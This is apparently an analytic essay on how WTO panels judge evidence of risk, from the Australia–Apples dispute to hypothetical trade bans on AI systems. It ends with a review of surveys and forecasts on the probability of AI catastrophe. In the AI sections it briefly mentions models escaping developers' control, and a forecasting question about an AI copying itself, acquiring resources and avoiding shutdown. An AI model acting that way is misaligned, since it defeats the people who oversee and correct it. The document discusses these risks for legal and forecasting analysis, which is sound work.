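The Panel's other specialist in risk assessment, Dr Schrader, said that the even distribution was the least realistic option but useful where uncertainty is high and nobody can say which value is most likely. Australia complained that the Panel had ignored the favourable part of this testimony. The WTO Appellate Body answered that the Panel had not rejected even distributions in general, only the use of one with this band.

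### Reviewers asked how the assessors got there

Dr Deckers and Dr Paulin, the Panel's fire blight specialists, agreed with Australia that the consequences of the disease could be "high". The Panel still found that Australia's evaluation of the consequences was not objective and coherent. Australia saw this as a contradiction.

In paragraph 298 of its report, the WTO Appellate Body explained why the assessment was not sound. As in the 2008 hormones ruling, a panel reviews whether an assessment is objective and coherent, meaning that the evidence supports it, not whether its results are correct. This protects governments whose conclusions most experts reject, but a conclusion the experts share can still fail if the assessors did not reach it by sound reasoning.

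The agreement was also weaker than it looked. Dr Paulin was thinking of the international consequences of an outbreak, not the damage in Australia. Dr Deckers said the damage would depend on the weather, which varies by region and year. The Appellate Body did concede that the Panel would have been clearer if it had addressed these statements explicitly. It said the same about the statements of Dr Cross, the midge specialist, who thought some of Australia's scores too severe but called its overall conclusion on the midge's consequences "objective and credible".

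Australia also argued that a panel should test only the final conclusion for objectivity and coherence, and should check the intermediate estimates only to see whether they fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected this argument because it confused evidence with reasoning. Assessors are free to rely on any legitimate science, but a panel can check whether their conclusions follow from it. In step 1, the assessors put the probability that the bacteria are present in an orchard at 100%. According to Raja, the Panel accepted that their sources were respected and qualified, but found that the sources did not support the claim that the bacteria are always there.

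Australia's approach would also have left reviewers with almost nothing to review, because all the assessors' reasoning was in the steps. They gave no separate reasons for the final result, which a computer produced.

Australia also argued that the Panel should have asked whether each fault was serious enough to matter. This argument has some force, since correcting a small error may not change the result. But the Appellate Body held that a panel need not weigh each fault separately if the faults are serious enough together. This makes sense for a chain of probabilities, because modest exaggerations multiply. If each of four estimates is twice as high as it should be, the result is 16 times too high.

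### A midge that lives for a few days

The problem with the numbers for the leafcurling midge was that a thirtyfold change in one of them left the final risk rating the same. The assessors first estimated that 4.1% of the apples would carry the midge, but data that New Zealand had supplied in 2005 gave 0.13%. When they ran the simulation with both figures, the likelihood of an outbreak was "high" with their own and "moderate" with New Zealand's. Their rules treated "high" and "moderate" alike when combining them with consequences, so the risk was "low" both times.

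The Panel objected mostly that the assessors had not properly considered the midge's biology. Adult midges live only a few days and emerge from their cocoons over a long period, so a female that emerges in an Australian rubbish bin may never meet a male. Some cocoons on apples contain no living midge, and parasites kill the midges in others. The assessors had also not established where in Australia the climate would suit the insect. The simulation could not make up for these omissions.

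The assessors did use figures well when they worked out how many apples to inspect, because the results follow from simple assumptions that anyone can test. If 0.17% of apples carry the midge and inspectors look at 600 from each batch, the probability that they find none is (1 − 0.0017)⁶⁰⁰, or about 36%. About 0.06% of all apples (36% of 0.17%) would therefore be infested and get through, which is the figure in Australia's analysis. If they inspected 3,000 apples, they would miss fewer than one such batch in a hundred.

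Figures also made the exposure error easy to find. If the assessors had written only that exposure was "negligible", New Zealand could not have shown how much the final result depended on the one-in-a-million ceiling. A wrong number is easier to challenge than a vague word, which is a good reason to use numbers even though they don't improve the reasoning behind them.

### Expert judgement and the duty to write it down

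Nobody had measured most of what the assessors needed to know. Where evidence was scarce or the biology varied widely, they relied on their expert judgement.

The Panel accepted that assessors may do this, but said that expert judgement is "not a substitute for scientific data". It objected that the assessors had sometimes relied on judgement where evidence was available, without saying why. They had also discussed the relevant factors at length but given little information about how they turned the discussion into numbers.

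Australia replied that Article 5.1 asks for an assessment "as appropriate to the circumstances", and that this should allow some flexibility when evidence is thin. It also argued that the international standards on plant pests, ISPM 2 and ISPM 11, require assessors to identify where they used expert judgement and what uncertainty made it necessary, but not to explain how they reached a particular judgement.

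The WTO Appellate Body disagreed on both points. It held, as in the salmon case, that uncertainty was no excuse, and that the standards require assessors to document the whole process. Reviewers may examine judgement like any other part of the reasoning. Australia's assessors should have explained how they reached their judgements at the intermediate steps.

The Appellate Body also reasoned that by choosing to calculate probabilities, Australia had suggested some confidence in the evidence. If Australia had thought the evidence insufficient for an assessment, it could have acted provisionally under Article 5.7. This seems a little unfair, since assessors may use ranges because they are unsure. But a government that presents a figure of 3.9% can't easily object when reviewers ask where it came from.

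Proper documentation need not be elaborate or favour the exporter. As an invented example, suppose the assessors had consulted five insect specialists about exposure. Four put the chance at about one in 100 million per infested apple, and the fifth, citing a study of flies on rotting fruit, put it at one in 10 million. The assessors adopted the fifth estimate out of caution and said so.

If the estimate had been one in ten million, the annual chance of an outbreak would have been about 0.009, and the assessors' rules would still have required the conditions. At one in 100 million, the chance would have been just under 0.001, and the rules would not have required them. New Zealand could then have challenged the study of flies, and a panel could have asked whether it was legitimate science and whether the estimate followed from it, but Australia might have won.

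### Should reviewers leave some choices alone?

Schropp thinks the Appellate Body gave panels too little guidance on assessments where knowledge is scarce. He distinguishes risk, where assessors know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from three harder situations. Under uncertainty they know only the outcomes, under ambiguity only the probabilities, and under ignorance neither.

He argues that assessors must make subjective choices even when their knowledge is good. An outbreak might ruin commercial orchards, kill trees in people's gardens and harm wild plants. No common unit measures all three, and people reasonably disagree about which matters most, so no result is objectively correct. He thinks reviewers should not challenge which effects the assessors include, whose point of view they measure them from, how they weigh them, how detailed a chain of causes they use, or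 whether they use numbers at all.

Much of this is convincing. If Australia cares more about its wild plants than New Zealand does, WTO adjudicators should not overrule that preference.

But most of the errors that sank Australia's analysis were of another kind. Whether every orchard in New Zealand harbours fire blight is a question of fact. The choice of a band for "negligible" events looks more like a choice of method, and Australia defended it as one, but reviewers were comparing the assessors' number with the assessors' own definition. Nobody needs to share New Zealand's values to see that something that happens 75 times a year doesn't fit the words "almost certainly not".

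The main difficulty with exempting assessors' choices from review is that reviewers cannot tell why a choice was made unless the assessors explain it. A high estimate may reflect caution, a misread study or a wish to protect Tasmanian growers. If assessors only have to say that they used their judgement, a government that wants to keep out foreign fruit can raise its estimates until the simulation gives the result it needs.

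Schropp doesn't really deny this. He wants assessors to explain in detail how they chose and ranked their criteria, and he warns that probability calculations under uncertainty may give "precise, but ultimately worthless results". He would presumably have let Australia use a simulation while doubting that it was wise.

The Panel did not condemn every judgement that lacked data. Schropp assumes that no literature existed on how close the assessors' categories of shops and packing houses are to their categories of plants, so the assessors used expert judgement. According to Raja, the Panel let these estimates stand because New Zealand had not made a prima facie case against them. The burden of proof thus gives assessors some of the protection that Schropp wants.

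Peel (2012), in *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)*, argues that the Appellate Body has not given a strong justification for how closely panels examine the science, and that the degree of scrutiny should vary with the nature of the risk. Panels might then defer more to a government facing a poorly understood hazard than to one facing a familiar pest.

This would fit new hazards better than a single standard does, but someone would have to decide which kind of hazard a case involves, and governments would have a strong incentive to call theirs poorly understood. The approach might not have helped Australia much. Fire blight was a familiar disease, although scientists knew little about whether insects carry it from discarded apples. Even with more deference, a panel would have needed to see how the assessors derived a range of zero to one in a million from what they knew.

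WTO members adopted the two reports on 17 December 2010 (University of Reading, 2010), and Australia had until 17 August 2011 to comply (MFAT, New Zealand's foreign ministry). The rulings did not establish that the apples were safe. The Panel found that Australia could meet its goal by admitting only mature apples without symptoms, but the Appellate Body reversed the Panel's reasoning and could not settle the question itself.

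Schropp reports that Australia's quarantine service drafted a new analysis within six months of the ruling, after taking nearly eight years over the earlier one. The new analysis concluded that all three pests in the dispute were within Australia's accepted level of risk if New Zealand's growers followed their normal commercial practices, and recommended no additional quarantine measures. Australia had a motive to reach that conclusion, having just lost the case. Still, the bacteria had not changed since 2006, so at least one of Australia's two answers must have come mostly from its assessors' assumptions.

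## Would these rules apply to a ban on an AI system?

The disputes so far have all concerned food and farm products. If a government banned a foreign AI system because it feared a catastrophe, the SPS Agreement would not ordinarily apply, so the government would not need the kind of risk assessment that Australia and Japan failed to produce. It would have to defend the ban under other WTO rules, which also require evidence of a risk but are much less specific about what form that evidence must take.

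### Why a ban on AI is not a quarantine measure

Annex A of the SPS Agreement defines a sanitary or phytosanitary measure by its purpose. The measure has to protect:

- animals or plants from pests, diseases, or organisms that carry or cause disease
- people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed
- people from pests, or from diseases that animals, plants or their products carry
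- the country from other damage that pests do

A model that helps criminals shut down a power grid, or one that escapes its developers' control, fits none of these descriptions, even if it could kill many people. Whether a measure is covered depends on the source of the harm, not the technology involved. If a country refused mangoes because the exporter had replaced its human inspectors with AI cameras, that would be an SPS measure, because its purpose would be to keep out fruit flies.

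A ban on a model that could help somebody design a pathogen comes closer to meeting the definition of an SPS measure. The definition covers risks to plants and animals from disease-causing organisms, and it does not expressly require the imported product to carry the organism. The 2006 EC–Biotech Panel read it broadly enough to cover indirect harm, such as a modified crop breeding with its wild relatives. So if a government banned a biological design tool for fear of an engineered wheat fungus, opponents of the ban could argue that it was an SPS measure, since they would want the stricter rules to apply.

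The text is narrower for human diseases. It covers diseases in food and diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, but not a virus engineered to pass from person to person. A ban meant to prevent a human pandemic would therefore probably fall outside the SPS Agreement, while one meant to protect wheat might fall inside it. This odd result arises because the drafters were thinking about quarantine.

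A panel would probably hesitate to treat the ban as a quarantine measure even if the feared harm were a wheat disease. The danger comes from a person who uses the model, and the same reasoning would turn restrictions on DNA synthesisers or microbiology textbooks into quarantine measures. If a panel did treat the ban as one, the government would have to meet the three-part test from Australia–Salmon, because the feared harm would be a plant disease. The EC–Biotech panel also treated one requirement with two purposes as two measures, so a ban meant to prevent both crop disease and loss of control over AI could face two sets of rules.

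### Inside a product or over the internet

If the AI comes inside a robot, a car or a toy, the WTO's rules on goods apply, namely the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement). If people use the AI online, the supplier is providing a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, points out that companies embed AI in both goods and services, so the same model could come under different rules depending on how a company sells it.

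WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service, so it is unclear which rules cover a model whose developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. A robot that sends its questions to a model on a foreign server is also hard to classify, because it involves both goods and services.

Whether an AI system is classified as a good or a service affects whether the government needs to justify a ban. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, explain that an import ban on goods would appear to breach the GATT's general rule against quantitative restrictions. For services, a government must open its market and treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only where it has made specific commitments. A government that made none for the relevant services could shut out every foreign model without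 evidence of danger, as long as it treated all countries alike.

Many of these commitments date from the 1990s and were not written with chatbots in mind, but they can still cover newer services. In US–Gambling (2005), the Appellate Body found that the United States had opened its market to online betting through an entry for "other recreational services", although the United States said it had never intended to do so.

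If a ban breaches a duty, the outcome depends on whether an exception justifies it. The TBT Agreement differs slightly because Article 2.2 is itself a duty.

| Rule | What it covers | What the evidence must show | Who must make the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPS Article 5.1 | Pests, diseases and unsafe food | The likelihood of the harm or, for food, its potential | The complaining country |
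| TBT Article 2.2 | Mandatory rules on the characteristics of products | Whether the rule restricts trade more than necessary, given the risks | The complaining country |
| GATT Article XX(b) | Goods, where a measure breaches the GATT | That a risk to life or health exists and the measure is necessary to protect against it | The country that imposed the measure |
| GATS Article XIV(b) | Services, where a measure breaches the GATS | The same as for goods | The country that imposed the measure |
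| Security exceptions | Mainly arms, nuclear materials, war and international emergencies | That the situation is of one of these kinds | The country that imposed the measure |

### Rules for products that contain AI

In EC–Asbestos (2001) and EC–Sardines (2002), the Appellate Body set three conditions for a "technical regulation" under the TBT Agreement. The rule must apply to an identifiable product, lay down its characteristics and be mandatory. In EC–Asbestos, France had banned asbestos and products that contain it. The Appellate Body suggested that a ban on the bare fibres might not qualify, but a rule that no product may contain asbestos does, because it sets a characteristic by stating what products must not contain. By the same logic, a law banning toys that contain a certain AI model would probably be a technical regulation, while a law banning only the model itself might not be.

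Marta Soprana, a trade-law scholar, argued in 2024 that the European Union's AI Act meets the three conditions because it applies to products that use AI, sets requirements according to their risk, and is mandatory. But many AI rules concern how developers train, test and document a system, and WTO members have long disagreed about whether the TBT Agreement covers production methods that leave no trace in the finished product. The Appellate Body has asked for a sufficient connection between the method and the product's characteristics. In a later dispute over palm oil, a Panel accepted that being "renewable" can be a characteristic of a fuel. A lawyer could argue that "tested for dangerous capabilities" is likewise a characteristic of a model. Azevedo lists whether AI fits the TBT Agreement as an open question.

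Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, "taking account of the risks non-fulfilment would create". Legitimate objectives include human health and safety and national security. Relevant considerations include the available scientific and technical information and the product's intended uses. The article does not require a government to have carried out a risk assessment, nor does it distinguish between "likelihood" and "potential". Panels consider the nature of the risks and the gravity of the consequences, so a government might justify a strict rule against a grave harm even if the likelihood of that harm is in doubt.

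A technical regulation that follows a relevant international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The two main standards bodies, ISO and IEC, had published 37 AI standards through their joint committee by August 2025. These may not help a government that wants to ban an AI system. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that ISO's work on trustworthiness does not specify how trustworthy a system has to be, which is a social and political choice. This choice is much like setting an appropriate level of protection under the SPS Agreement.

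### Asbestos

Article XX(b) is the GATT's exception for health measures, and EC–Asbestos is the leading case on what evidence of risk it requires. Canada, which exported chrysotile (white asbestos), argued that the Panel should have quantified the risk from cement products containing chrysotile instead of relying on the "hypotheses" of the French authorities.

The WTO Appellate Body replied that Article XX(b), like the SPS Agreement, lets a government evaluate risk either quantitatively or qualitatively. The Panel had evaluated it qualitatively, by describing the kind of risk involved. The diseases included two cancers, lung cancer and mesothelioma, and the scientists put the death rate at close to 100%. Nobody had identified a safe level or duration of exposure for either cancer.

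Canada also argued that the Panel should have followed the preponderance of the evidence. The WTO Appellate Body held that a panel need not do so under Article XX(b), extending to that article its ruling on minority opinions in EC–Hormones.

France did not need this rule. All four scientists who advised the Panel agreed that chrysotile cement was dangerous, international bodies had recognised chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977, and one member of the tribunal called the evidence "practically overwhelming". The ruling therefore does not show how a panel would treat a government whose experts were in a real minority. That makes it less encouraging than it sounds for anyone defending a restriction on AI, where experts disagree widely about the danger.

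Canada also argued that France could have used a milder measure, "controlled use", which would let people go on working with asbestos under safety rules. France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and the WTO Appellate Body held that it could not be expected to adopt an alternative that would continue the risk it wanted to stop. The Panel had found that the effectiveness of controlled use was still unproven, and especially doubtful for builders and people doing home repairs. Some risk could remain even where workers followed the rules more reliably.

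An AI company would probably propose its own version of controlled use, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access. This argument would be stronger than it was for asbestos if the model runs online, because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but weaker if people can download the model and run it themselves.

Evidence of risk can matter before a panel considers the exceptions. The GATT requires a government to treat imported products no less favourably than "like" domestic ones. The Panel in EC–Asbestos left health risk out of this comparison and found that chrysotile and its substitutes (PVA, cellulose and glass fibres) were like products. The Appellate Body reversed this, finding that Canada had not proved that the products were alike, given that chrysotile was a known carcinogen. Similarly, two chatbots that write equally good emails might not be "like" products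 if only one could help a user make a nerve agent. The complaining country would have to prove that they were.

### Tyres

Proving that a danger exists does not prove that a ban reduces it. In Brazil–Retreaded Tyres (2007), the European Communities challenged Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which are worn tyres with new treads. The risk came from waste tyres, which collect water where disease-carrying mosquitoes breed and can cause toxic fires.

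Brazil argued that its import ban would mean fewer waste tyres. A car tyre can usually be retreaded only once, so an imported retread becomes waste after its next use. Without imports, drivers would buy either new tyres, which could later be retreaded, or tyres retreaded in Brazil from old ones that would otherwise be waste. The argument depended on Brazilian tyres being fit for retreading, and the European Communities cited a study that put the retreading rate for car tyres in Brazil below 10%. The Panel considered that study and others, and found that at least some domestic tyres were being retreaded. It did not calculate how many waste tyres the ban would prevent.

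The WTO Appellate Body accepted this approach. It held that a ban need not be indispensable, but its contribution must be "material, not merely marginal or insignificant". A government can show this with figures or with qualitative reasoning from hypotheses, provided the hypotheses are tested and supported by sufficient evidence. The Appellate Body recognised that the results of some measures, such as those against climate change, appear only with time.

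This helps a government that wants to prevent something that has never happened, because it does not have to wait for the harm to occur before showing that its measure works. But it has to break its argument into steps that others can check, as Brazil did.

The WTO Appellate Body also rejected the European Communities' alternatives. Some, such as better enforcement of existing rules, complemented the ban rather than replacing it. Landfills and incineration had their own risks, and recycling cost too much to dispose of enough tyres. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* records that the ban was provisionally justified under Article XX(b).

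Brazil still lost, because the opening words of Article XX forbid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. It had exempted its partners in the South American trade bloc Mercosur from the ban on retreaded tyres after a Mercosur tribunal ruling, and Brazilian courts had let local companies import used tyres for retreading. InforMEA's *Brazil — Measures Affecting Imports of Retreaded Tyres* (2007) gives the Mercosur exemption as the ground for the European complaint. The Panel had accepted the exemption because few tyres came in under it, but the Appellate Body held that the reason for discriminating must relate to the purpose of the ban. A government that banned a foreign model as a threat to humanity but admitted an equally capable one from a trade partner would have the same problem.

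### Models offered online

Article XIV(b) of the GATS uses the same words as the GATT about protecting life and health, and in US–Gambling the Appellate Body treated its rulings on the GATT exceptions as relevant to the GATS exceptions. A government defending a ban on an online model would therefore probably rely on the asbestos and tyres rulings, although there is little case law on Article XIV(b) itself. Neither ruling requires the government to evaluate likelihood in the way that Australia–Salmon does.

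A country defending a ban might also rely on Article XIV(a), which covers public morals and public order and which the United States used in US–Gambling. Some fears about AI, such as mass manipulation, fit this clause better than one about life and health.

### Security exceptions

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The exception covers nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, and measures taken in time of war or other "emergency in international relations". The GATS has a similar one. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* predicts that such claims will be almost unavoidable for AI, because AI has both civilian and military uses, and warns that they may have no natural limit.

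The security exceptions have some legal limits. In Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019), a Panel held that it, rather than the government, could decide whether an emergency existed. The government has wide discretion over what is necessary, but its measures must be plausible as protection against that emergency. In 2022 another Panel rejected the American defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because it found no such emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

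To use these exceptions, a government needs evidence about relations between states, but very little about the danger from the product. It could invoke them against a model that a hostile neighbour might use to attack its power grid during a crisis. It would have more trouble invoking them against a model from a friendly country that it feared would escape its developers' control by accident, even if that were the greater danger. The TBT Agreement's reference to national security is broader because it does not require an emergency, but a government relying on it must satisfy a panel that its rule is necessary.

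### What has happened so far

WTO members have mostly discussed AI rules in the TBT Committee, where they notify each other of draft regulations and raise "specific trade concerns" about them. The European Union notified its draft AI Act in November 2021. One reason it gave for regulating was that many algorithms are opaque, meaning it is hard to tell how they produce their results. Under the SPS Agreement, that would be a reason to look for evidence, but it would not count as a risk assessment.

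In March 2022 China objected that the draft defined "AI systems" too broadly and that authorities would have access to source code. The European Union replied that the definition drew on one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and that authorities would have to give reasons when requesting the code. In later meetings China raised the procedures for checking high-risk systems and the size of the penalties. These exchanges were mainly about scope and cost to exporters, not whether the European Union had shown that the harms were likely.

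By June 2025 members had notified roughly 500 measures on digital products, including drones, self-driving vehicles and connected devices, and about 50 of these had led to specific trade concerns. The committee's minutes record few detailed discussions of the merits, and members settle many concerns privately.

As of late 2026, no government appears to have filed a WTO dispute over a safety restriction on an AI system. The closest case is probably China's December 2022 complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, which developers use to train AI. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement. Governments have also blocked AI services, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, but because of concerns about personal data rather than catastrophe.

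Azevedo thinks the WTO could supply the binding rules that other organisations' AI principles lack, partly because it has a system for settling disputes. A losing country can still block a ruling, however, by appealing to the Appellate Body, which currently cannot hear appeals.

### Should panels borrow the SPS test?

The case for borrowing the risk assessment requirement is that AI gives governments the same temptation as farm trade did in the 1990s, which is to present protectionism as safety. *Trading Artificial Intelligence* observes that the prospect of large profits encourages governments to adopt strategic trade policies. A government that wanted to protect its own AI companies could claim to fear a catastrophe. That claim would be easier to test if the government had to write down how likely the catastrophe is and why.

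Panels would have some precedent, because the Appellate Body applied reasoning from EC–Hormones to Article XX(b) in the asbestos case. But it applied only the parts that help the government imposing the restriction, which are that risk can be assessed qualitatively as well as quantitatively and that a minority scientific opinion can be enough. It did not apply the duty to evaluate likelihood, and would struggle to do so, because Australia–Salmon based that duty on the word "likelihood", which appears in the SPS Agreement's quarantine definition but not in Article XX(b). Differences in wording between treaties should matter at least as much as differences within one paragraph of the SPS Agreement.

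Borrowing only the duty to assess risk would also be lopsided. The SPS Agreement pairs that duty with Article 5.7, an exception for insufficient evidence, which Article XX(b) lacks. The defending government already bears the initial burden of proof under Article XX(b). Adding the SPS test would leave it worse off than Australia was over salmon, and it would have to assess a hazard that scientists understand less well.

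*Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* argues that several SPS standards, including those on ascertainable risk and likelihood, cannot apply to every SPS dispute. It would be strange to extend them to AI before settling that question. They would also be difficult to apply to AI in practice. Assessors of fish diseases can follow the OIE's guidelines, but *Trading Artificial Intelligence* suggests that conventional testing may not give definitive results for AI systems that draw inferences from new information. It also raises the question of how to validate a system that outperforms its human examiners.

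These objections seem strong enough to keep the SPS test out of the other agreements. But this makes less practical difference than it appears to for a government that can only say a catastrophe is possible, because the tyres ruling would still require evidence for each step of its argument.

The difference between Article XX(b) and the quarantine rules matters when a government has good evidence that a danger exists but doesn't know how large it is. If ten equally capable models could give terrorists dangerous help and the government banned one, the terrorists would use another, so the ban would contribute almost nothing to reducing the danger. If only one model could give that help, banning it would remove nearly all the danger from AI models, whether the yearly chance of an attack is one in a hundred or one in a million. Under Article XX(b), the government could show a material contribution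 without choosing between those figures, although a panel would still weigh the ban against the trade it stopped. Under the quarantine rules, a risk assessment that gave so wide a range for the chance of an attack, without reasons for either end, would probably fail.

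## What evidence is there on how likely an AI catastrophe is?

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Researchers have instead asked people's opinions, multiplied judged probabilities together and studied how AI systems behave in tests. Estimates vary widely. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10%. In a 2022 tournament, a group of highly accurate forecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction this century at 0.38%.

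### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth in a series of surveys that Katja Grace has led since 2016, asking people who publish at leading AI venues what they expect from the technology. Her team collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, so they predate the incidents that made the subject front-page news that summer. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023, and about 10% replied. After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 were left.

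The main question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant asks only about catastrophes that result from human inability to control AI, and the other only about the next 100 years. Each respondent sees one of the three questions, chosen at random.

The median answer to the main question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a little too far, since about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which is a high probability for the end of humanity.

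The median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% about a year later, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people like round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction and 20% to an extremely good one. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

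### How much the wording matters

In 2022 and 2023, the question about losing control got a median answer of 10%, while the main question got 5%. The 100-year version, which Grace's team added in 2023, also got 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of several ways AI could destroy humanity and can't be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers, not any individual's. Perhaps respondents gave a higher probability when the question named a cause because that made the outcome easier to imagine.

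AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's defence of her methods, describes an experiment that found a much larger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave extinction probabilities close to a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way.

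If most survey respondents are like this, then "5%" may stand for something tiny. Grace doubts it. Somebody whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%, and many respondents gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who had not. These are good arguments against the idea that people mean far less than they write, but weaker ones against the idea that many of them have no stable number in mind until asked.

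The same researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive give some support to the second idea. The 2024 respondents' median forecast was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for every occupation becoming automatable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes a gap of more than 69 years between the answers to similar questions in an earlier round. Grace lists this inconsistency first among her survey's weaknesses.

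She also admits that it is not entirely clear which outcomes the respondents had in mind. "Disempowerment" is vaguer than "extinction", and some respondents wrote in comments that they were thinking of something other than extinction.

### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the question and connects it with effective altruism, a movement that has made AI one of its main causes. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to respond. Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that people who had barely thought about the effects of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The last point is the most convincing, because such people had little reason to take part out of fear. Portfolio adds another possible bias, which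 is that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

Samples taken without these precautions can be heavily skewed by who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. On a question adapted from Grace's, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the organisers had also added a remark about AI development going on unimpeded.

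More than 4,000 AI researchers were asked a different question in another survey, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict Grace's result, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry more about deepfakes. In her survey, 83% of respondents called AI-assisted misinformation a substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 30% found it "very plausible" that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. These answers don't give a probability, since respondents could have meant anything from 1% to 90% by "plausible".

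*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The models' agreement with the researchers is probably not independent evidence, since the models were trained on a lot of writing by people who worry about AI, and perhaps on the surveys themselves.

### "Greater than 10%"

In September 2026 the 10% figure appeared outside the academic literature. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that his industry was gambling with people's lives, and Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* stresses that this was not the company's official estimate and that Hubinger considered the risk from current models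 low.

His claim is much stronger than the survey result, though the number is nearly the same. He meant everybody dying within ten years, whereas the survey also counted lasting disempowerment and set no date. The claim then became more alarming as it spread. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) shortens the period for humanity being wiped out to "this decade", which would leave a little over three years.

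Other prominent researchers gave similar answers, with varying confidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% within a decade seemed not unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. In interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit, Geoffrey Irving put extinction at about one in two and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at no less than 10%. Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative because it approached people it knew and mostly those with something to say agreed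 to take part, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

These people know the systems better than almost anyone, so their fear is some evidence of the risk. But outsiders can't check a figure given without supporting analysis, and Dr Lucier's estimate of one cancer in a million had the same problem.

### Forecasters and specialists

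In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies whether better methods produce better forecasts, held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, and the others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. Participants first made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams for months, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive explanations.

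The AI specialists and the superforecasters disagreed widely about AI, and months of discussion changed neither group's estimates much. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

The two groups may never have really engaged with each other. So the Institute tried again with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Again neither side moved much. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources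 and avoid being shut down. On average, the group expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point.

The two groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a major fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%. They seem to disagree mostly about how soon the harm could come and how severe it could be, which is also what matters most to a government deciding what to do this year.

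In 2025 the Institute checked the tournament forecasts whose dates had passed. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but participants who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risk. This weakens both the claim that the superforecasters' record makes their low figure reliable and the claim that recent progress shows the specialists are right about extinction.

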